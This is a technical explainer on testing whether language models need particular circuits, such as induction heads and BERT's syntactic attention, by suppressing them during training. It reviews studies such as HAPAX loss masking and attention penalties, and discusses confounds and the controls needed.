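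The single-head runs by Singh and colleagues show that a head's importance in the trained network can differ greatly from its importance for learning. Head 3 contributed most to solving the task in the full network, but the network could learn the task without it. Switching off the other seven heads at the end of training lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, but switching them off from the start delayed the phase change.

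## Suppressing the circuit during training and reading the result

To find out whether a model could have learned a capability without a circuit, a researcher has to train the model while preventing the circuit from forming and see whether the capability still develops.

Chen and colleagues explain why ablation is a poor substitute for suppression during training by comparing the ablated component to the human tailbone. A component may have been useful early in training and then stopped contributing, while other parts of the network learned to cancel its output. Removing it from the finished model does damage because those parts no longer have anything to cancel. If the component never forms, the network never comes to depend on it.

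| Circuit under suppression | Capability | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Never develops | The model needs the circuit to learn the capability, unless the intervention harmed the capability directly |
| Absent | Develops late, or only partly | The circuit helps, but another mechanism can do some of its work |
| Absent | Develops fully and on time | The circuit isn't necessary, though ordinary models may still use it |
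| Weakened | Develops fully and on time | A strong circuit isn't necessary, but a weak one might be |
| Low score, but the model still performs the circuit's computation | Any result | Nothing about the computation, because the intervention didn't stop it |

If another circuit takes over, it may still perform induction with different heads, in which case the experiment hasn't tested whether the capability needs induction. If the replacement produces the capability through some other mechanism, induction isn't necessary. A researcher can look for a replacement by applying the same ablations to the model trained with the circuit suppressed and to an ordinary one. If different ablations remove the capability in each model, the models probably learned it in different ways.

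### Why a low circuit score isn't enough

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues) reports several attempts to suppress induction heads before one worked. The first attempt added the prefix-matching score to the training loss, which penalized the model for attending where an induction head would.

When the penalty was computed on repeated random tokens, the model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept copying in ordinary text. When it was computed on the training text itself, prefix-matching scores fell on both kinds of text, but the model could still complete repeated random sequences because its heads had learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position.

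They also reset any head to random weights once its prefix-matching score passed 0.3. A 160-million-parameter model trained this way formed three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the optimiser's running averages for those heads, training stalled and prefix-matching scores rose in every head.

Blocking a fixed list of heads would have a similar weakness, since the heads that perform induction change during training. In Pythia 1B, Xu found a group of early induction heads. Removing them when the circuit formed lowered accuracy on artificial induction sequences by 10.2 points, but removing them at the end of training did not lower it.

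A better way to suppress the circuit is to change how much the model gains from copying. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet changed how much different tokens counted in training a 3-million-parameter language model. Reducing the weight of induction patterns prevented the circuit from forming, while increasing it made induction heads form earlier and become stronger.

### Training a model not to copy

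Şahin and colleagues took a similar approach in much larger models. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the training loss if the token completes a pair that appeared earlier in the same context. The second time "Mrs Dursley" appears, for example, "Dursley" doesn't count towards the loss. The model still receives that token as input, and "Dursley" still counts when it follows a word it hasn't followed before.

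The HAPAX study compared two models with 1 billion parameters, one trained normally and one with HAPAX, using Pythia's settings and the same initial weights. Both processed 41.7 billion tokens, but HAPAX excluded 31.7% of them from the loss. As a control, the study also trained a third model for 5,000 steps, excluding the same number of tokens from each context but choosing them at random.

| Training | Accuracy on repeated random tokens at step 5,000 | Validation loss at step 5,000 (nats) |
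|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random mask | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The random mask barely affected copying, so HAPAX must have suppressed copying through its choice of tokens, not their number. HAPAX also harmed performance on tasks whose answer appears in the prompt. For example, accuracy at picking the first of three listed words was 94.9% in the normal model and 19.1% in the HAPAX model.

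The suppression was incomplete. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% below the normal model's. If the normal model was still at about 94%, the HAPAX model had climbed from 13% to roughly 30%.

The HAPAX model also had fewer and weaker induction heads. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads suddenly reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. Only one head did in the HAPAX model, and it took about 1,800 steps to emerge. Six of the ten highest-scoring HAPAX heads lowered the probability of the token an induction head would copy, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model.

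These reversed heads make sense given how the mask works. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" has appeared and the text reaches "Mrs" again. The next token counts toward the loss if it is "Potter" but not if it is "Dursley", so copying the earlier pair is always wrong on the tokens that count. HAPAX therefore trains the model not to copy, in addition to removing the reward for copying.

### Few-shot tasks without copying

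The main question was whether the model would still learn abstractive tasks, which are few-shot tasks whose answers it can't copy from the prompt. For example, it has to complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Şahin and colleagues tested 34 such tasks with five examples per prompt.

Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the correct one often appears among the examples. The researchers therefore ran each task twice, once with randomly chosen examples (the standard evaluation) and once with only examples whose answers differed from the correct one (target exclusion). They also trained a normal model and a HAPAX model, each with 2.8 billion parameters, on 52.4 billion tokens.

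| Model size and evaluation | Normal | HAPAX | Tasks significantly better with normal training | Tasks significantly better with HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, standard | 20.6% | 19.5% | 9 | 13 |
| 1 billion, target exclusion | 15.1% | 22.1% | 2 | 26 |
| 2.8 billion, standard | 23.0% | 25.2% | 8 | 19 |
| 2.8 billion, target exclusion | 18.4% | 30.3% | 0 | 29 |

The standard evaluation lets a model gain by repeating labels from the prompt, while target exclusion penalises repeating them and favours a model that has learned not to. On sentiment classification, excluding the target lowered the normal 1-billion-parameter model's score from 64.6% to 2.7% and raised the HAPAX model's from 17.4% to 36.8%. The HAPAX models' large lead under target exclusion is therefore weak evidence that they learned the tasks better.

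The fairest comparison uses tasks in which almost every item has its own answer, so the two evaluations give nearly the same result. On eight translation tasks, the HAPAX model averaged 6.1% and the normal model 4.3%. On four tasks about plurals, past tenses, synonyms and antonyms, the HAPAX model averaged 39.8% and the normal model 30.3%. The translation scores are too low to support a strong conclusion, but the other scores show that the HAPAX model was still capable of abstractive learning. Scores on most tasks also rose when the prompt had five examples instead of one, so the models were using the examples and not just recalling facts.

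HAPAX didn't delay this learning either. Under target exclusion, accuracy began to rise at about the same time in the normal and HAPAX models. In two additional seeds, accuracy stayed below 3% in both kinds of model until step 3,000 (about 6.3 billion tokens) and then rose in both together. The normal models' in-context learning score had already peaked at step 1,600 (about 3.4 billion tokens), so by this stricter measure, abstractive learning didn't coincide with the phase change.

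The standard evaluation can hide that gap, because a model that has learned to copy can raise its score by repeating labels. During training, the two evaluations differed by an average of 4.7 percentage points for the normal model and 0.8 for HAPAX. Copied labels may also explain some of the early rise in few-shot accuracy that Yin and Steinhardt saw when induction heads formed.

The main comparison uses one seed per condition. Two additional seeds, run on different hardware with a different number format, gave the same pattern, with eight or nine strong induction heads under normal training and one or two under HAPAX.

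### What the in-context learning score measures

Under normal training, the in-context learning score in the additional seeds rose to 0.45 nats, then settled at about 0.42. Under HAPAX, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, which means the models predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th.

Some of this follows from the design, because repeated pairs are more common late in a text and HAPAX gives the model no reason to predict them by any method. The normal model's result is more informative. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated its score using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th, the sudden rise disappeared and the score was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's.

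So the jump in the in-context learning score mainly reflects copying, which makes this a case of double measurement. On tokens that copying can't predict, models get better at using earlier text only gradually.

### What HAPAX means for the original claim

Olsson and colleagues' claim was about the loss, and the HAPAX result largely supports it, since suppressing copying removed the jump in their score. The experiment counts much more against the broader idea that the same phase change gives models the ability to learn abstractive tasks from examples. A normal phase change isn't necessary for that ability, at least at these model sizes.

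Induction may still play a part in abstractive learning. The HAPAX models still had some induction heads, and a few weak ones might be enough to help other mechanisms get started. Induction heads may also be hard to eliminate. Şahin and colleagues took the fourth-layer output of the normal model at step 5,000, which carries previous-token information, and inserted it into the untrained network. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, so some heads have a slight tendency towards induction from the start. Previous-token heads are also useful for other purposes, such as combining pieces of words, so they form even when training doesn't reward copying.

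The HAPAX model may also have learned the tasks differently. Removing just two previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero, whereas the HAPAX model's accuracy fell more gradually as more of these heads were removed. Function-vector heads and concept heads developed under HAPAX too, but they may have relied on different earlier components. A normal model could still depend on components that induction also uses.

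A further complication is that HAPAX leaves 31.7% of tokens out of the loss and averages over the rest, so each remaining token has 1/0.683, or about 1.46, times its usual weight. Only tokens that copying can't predict now count towards the loss, whereas they make up about 68% of the counted tokens in normal training. If induction heads normally help with abstractive learning, this extra emphasis could have compensated for suppressing them. The random mask doesn't control for this emphasis, because it leaves the proportion at about 68%.

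Biderman and colleagues' 2026 position paper is more positive about the original link. They call induction heads a success story for the study of training, and say later results have "deepened and complicated" the connection with in-context learning. They cite findings that in-context learning can be confined to an early stage of training, and that models rely less on induction heads for tasks they have memorised. They argue that we can be confident in an association once researchers have confirmed it throughout training and across different settings.

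That confidence seems justified for copying and for the falling-loss measure. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* adds support. In finished models with unusual architectures, removing induction heads lowered the in-context learning score more than removing function-vector heads did. But an association can appear in many settings because the same common cause is present in each. For abstractive tasks, HAPAX broke the association by intervening during training, which is stronger evidence than more examples of shared timing.

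### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues got a different result when they suppressed BERT's attention between grammatically linked words, the pattern that precedes its improvement in grammar. They used a program to find the linked words in their training text, then added this term to the loss:

λ × the sum of γ over all linked pairs,

where γ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. The researchers trained three seeds for each setting. The table shows the averages after 100,000 steps, with grammar measured by how often the model preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair.

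| Syntactic attention | Grammar accuracy | General language tasks (average score) | Training objective without the penalty (loss, nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74% | 0.74 | 1.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 67% | 0.69 | 2.02 |
| Promoted throughout | 74% | 0.59 | 2.39 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 75% | 0.74 | 1.75 |

Suppressing the pattern removed the sharp improvement in grammar and lowered the final score from 24 to 17 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for developing complex grammatical abilities. But it seems to be necessary only for the sudden rise and for part of the final ability, while other mechanisms can supply the rest. Chen and colleagues also note that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

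Promoting the pattern served as an unintended control. It worsened the loss more than suppression did, yet grammar accuracy stayed at 74%, so general damage from altering the attention is unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy under suppression. Promoting it also didn't improve the final grammar score, so a stronger pattern isn't always better.

The penalty also applied to every head, not just those in the circuit. It therefore discouraged any mechanism from reading a grammatically linked word directly, whether or not the mechanism used specialised heads. The result is good evidence that direct access to linked words matters for grammar, but weaker evidence that the specialised heads matter.

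The suppressed models came to rely on another strategy. Their loss dropped suddenly at around step 6,000, well before the normal drop between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Chen and colleagues infer that this strategy competes with syntactic attention, because it emerged earlier when they suppressed syntactic attention.

This result probably differs from HAPAX's because of how closely the capability depends on what the circuit does. A model needs information about "keys" to choose between "the keys is" and "the keys are", but it can produce "Cairo" without copying anything.

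### Do phase changes make models read less like people?

Aoyama and Wilcox used suppression to study how well a language model matches human reading, which gets worse after a phase change. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is harder to predict, so a model's probabilities can help predict reading times. To measure how much they help, the researchers fitted one regression using word length and frequency and another that also used the model's surprisal (its loss on each word). The increase in log-likelihood from the first regression to the second shows how well the model matches human reading.

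This match improves early in training and later gets worse, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Oh and Schuler had found the peak at about 2 billion tokens in every size of Pythia they tested. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that the number of tokens was a coincidence, and that the phase change in which induction heads and syntactic attention form started the decline.

The Pythia models can't show whether the peak follows the phase change or the token count, because they all have the same batch size and go through the phase change at about the same token count. Aoyama and Wilcox therefore trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which shifts the phase change. The peak moved with it, over a range of three orders of magnitude in training tokens, in three of four collections of reading times, all but MECO, which has known data problems. A peak fixed at 2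 billion tokens would not have moved, but some other change that responds to batch size in the same way could still explain the shift.

Models with no attention layers showed no peak followed by a decline, as the hypothesis predicts. But one-layer models did show a decline, even though they can't build the ordinary two-head induction circuit. Something else must have caused the decline, at least in those models.

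Next, the researchers tested whether particular heads worsened the match with human reading. They removed heads one at a time in five models, at five checkpoints each, and checked whether removing heads with high induction or syntax scores improved the match. This gave 200 correlations across the four reading collections. In the smallest Pythia model at 2 billion tokens, removing stronger induction heads helped more on one collection, with a correlation of 0.7, but in the GPT-2 models, removing stronger induction heads generally helped less. For syntactic heads, these directions were reversed.

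Aoyama and Wilcox report that no correlation stayed significant after they corrected for the number of tests. That conclusion looks too strict for the correlation of 0.7, which covers 48 heads. The standard formula gives it a p-value below one in a million, and the corrected threshold is 0.00025. The conflicting directions are a better reason to doubt that either kind of head directly causes the decline.

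The phase change could still alter what the model learns afterwards. To test this, Aoyama and Wilcox trained two-layer models on 10 billion tokens with a penalty on either syntactic attention or induction-style attention, using two strengths for each penalty.

The syntactic penalty generally improved the final match with human reading. On the Natural Stories collection, the match levelled off instead of declining under the weaker penalty and kept improving under the stronger one. On Dundee, the penalised models did worse than the normal model around the phase change but declined less and finished ahead. The induction penalty gave mixed results. It worsened the match on MECO at both strengths and on Natural Stories at the weaker strength.

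Suppression therefore reduced the decline without reliably preventing it, and the evidence is stronger for syntactic attention as a cause than for induction heads. But the syntactic penalty could plausibly have improved the match with human reading just by slowing learning, because after the peak, models that predict text better match human reading less well. The penalised models did learn less grammar, and the stronger the penalty, the less they learned. A penalty on attention between random pairs of words, adjusted to cause the same increase in loss, would help distinguish this explanation from an effect specific to syntactic attention.

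The induction penalty may not have stopped copying in ordinary text. Aoyama and Wilcox applied it to repeated random sequences, as Şahin and colleagues did in their first failed attempt. The prefix-matching score fell almost to zero, but they measured that score on random sequences too. The in-context learning score also fell, which suggests that the penalty had at least some effect on ordinary text.

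### Side effects as a new confound

An intervention on training can affect the capability without going through the circuit:

- intervention → circuit → capability
- intervention → another change in training → capability

The penalty used to suppress a circuit can itself be a confound, and it can even produce an effect at the expected time. When Aoyama and Wilcox penalised induction, the in-context learning score dropped below zero at around 64 million tokens, just when induction heads form in the normal model. They suggest that copying had begun to emerge and briefly increased the penalty. If so, the dip was a reaction to the penalty, and its depth doesn't show how much the normal model gains from induction heads.

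Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) give a clear account of this problem in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. They tracked its spectral entropy, which is high when a network's representations vary evenly in many directions and low when most of the variation lies in a few. In all ten runs, entropy fell before the network could solve new problems, an average of 1,020 steps before.

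To test whether the fall in entropy mattered, the researchers kept the representations spread out by mixing 10% of another example's representation into each one throughout training. This delayed generalisation by 5,060 steps, from an average of 14,360 to 19,420. The mixing might have worked by changing the overall size of the weights, so they repeated the experiment while rescaling the weights to match their normal size at each stage. The delay grew to about 8,300 steps, which rules out weight size as the only explanation.

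Truong and colleagues list several side effects that they did not rule out. Mixing could have altered how gradients flowed back through the network or changed the running averages that the optimiser uses to set the size of each update. It could also have interacted with the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights. Any of these might have slowed learning even if entropy itself had no effect. They therefore call their evidence "interventional" and not fully causal.

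Rescaling the weights lengthened the delay, so the control may also have had side effects. A run with rescaling but no mixing would show how much rescaling contributes. Most runs eventually generalised, including all ten with mixing alone, so the experiment is about what speeds up generalisation rather than what makes it possible.

Suppressing a circuit during training can also affect the rest of the network. A penalty on attention changes the gradients of every head it covers, and a mask on the loss changes which examples train the rest of the network. Researchers can't hold everything else constant, but they can check whether a similar disruption that leaves the circuit intact has the same effect.

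### Controls for a suppression experiment

The most important control is a matched disruption, which should resemble the real intervention in everything except its effect on the circuit. Suppose a normal model scores 30% on some task, a model with the circuit suppressed scores 18%, and a model with the matched disruption scores 25%. Of the 12-point drop, 5 points could come from disruption and the other 7 might come from losing the circuit.

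For HAPAX, a closer control than excluding random tokens would be to exclude tokens that are as easy to predict as the ones HAPAX excludes, but not by copying. The control also needs to run as long as the main experiment. The random-mask model stopped at step 5,000, not long after abstractive accuracy starts to rise, so it can't show how random masking affects the final scores.

Researchers who encourage a circuit to form need such controls too. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) describes training models on the same texts in different orders, one of which was designed to help a circuit form early. Compared with mixing the texts together, this order improved prediction of mathematics and code but not of web pages. An overall advantage remained after ordinary training had continued to 100 billion tokens. The content of the texts can't explain the difference, but their order could still have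 helped in ways unrelated to the circuit.

The next step is to vary how strongly training suppresses the circuit. If losing the circuit harms the capability, stronger suppression should usually do more harm. Şahin and colleagues trained a stricter HAPAX model by also excluding pairs of tokens similar to earlier ones, which removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss.

| Training | Drop in copying accuracy | Abstractive accuracy, standard | Abstractive accuracy, target exclusion |
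|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| HAPAX | 66% | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| Stricter HAPAX | 89% | 10.9% | 12.8% |

The stricter model's low scores could mean that abstractive learning needs a little induction, or they could equally come from losing more than half of the training signal, much of which had nothing to do with copying. Randomly masking 52.5% of tokens would help distinguish these explanations. The stricter model still did better than the normal one on translation, at 7.9% compared with 4.3%, which is some evidence against a strict need for copying.

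The timing of suppression matters because a circuit may be necessary only for part of training. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case involving neurons that respond to particular classes. Leavitt and Morcos found that these neurons were often harmful, and Ranadive and colleagues later found that networks needed them only briefly, early in training. A researcher who suppressed them throughout training couldn't tell when they were needed.

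The timing of suppression can also damage the model. In BERT, suppressing syntactic attention with a penalty for the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the model, although the advantage faded with longer training. Suppressing it until after the competing strategy had emerged kept the normal pattern from ever forming properly. Lifting the penalty while that strategy was emerging produced the worst models, probably because changing the objective during an abrupt transition is disruptive. To test whether induction is a stepping stone to abstractive learning, one could suppress copying only before abstractive accuracy begins to rise, or only afterwards, and include controls that change the loss at the same steps without affecting copying.

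Finally, the researcher should measure skills that don't depend on the circuit. HAPAX does well on this check, because its loss on tokens that copying couldn't predict was lower than the normal model's. In BERT, suppression lowered the average score on general language tasks from 0.74 to 0.69, nearly as large a drop as in grammar. But many of those tasks also require grammar, so they can't separate a specific effect from general damage. A cleaner comparison would test whether the model still knows which single words are common, since that requires no information about how words in a sentence relate.
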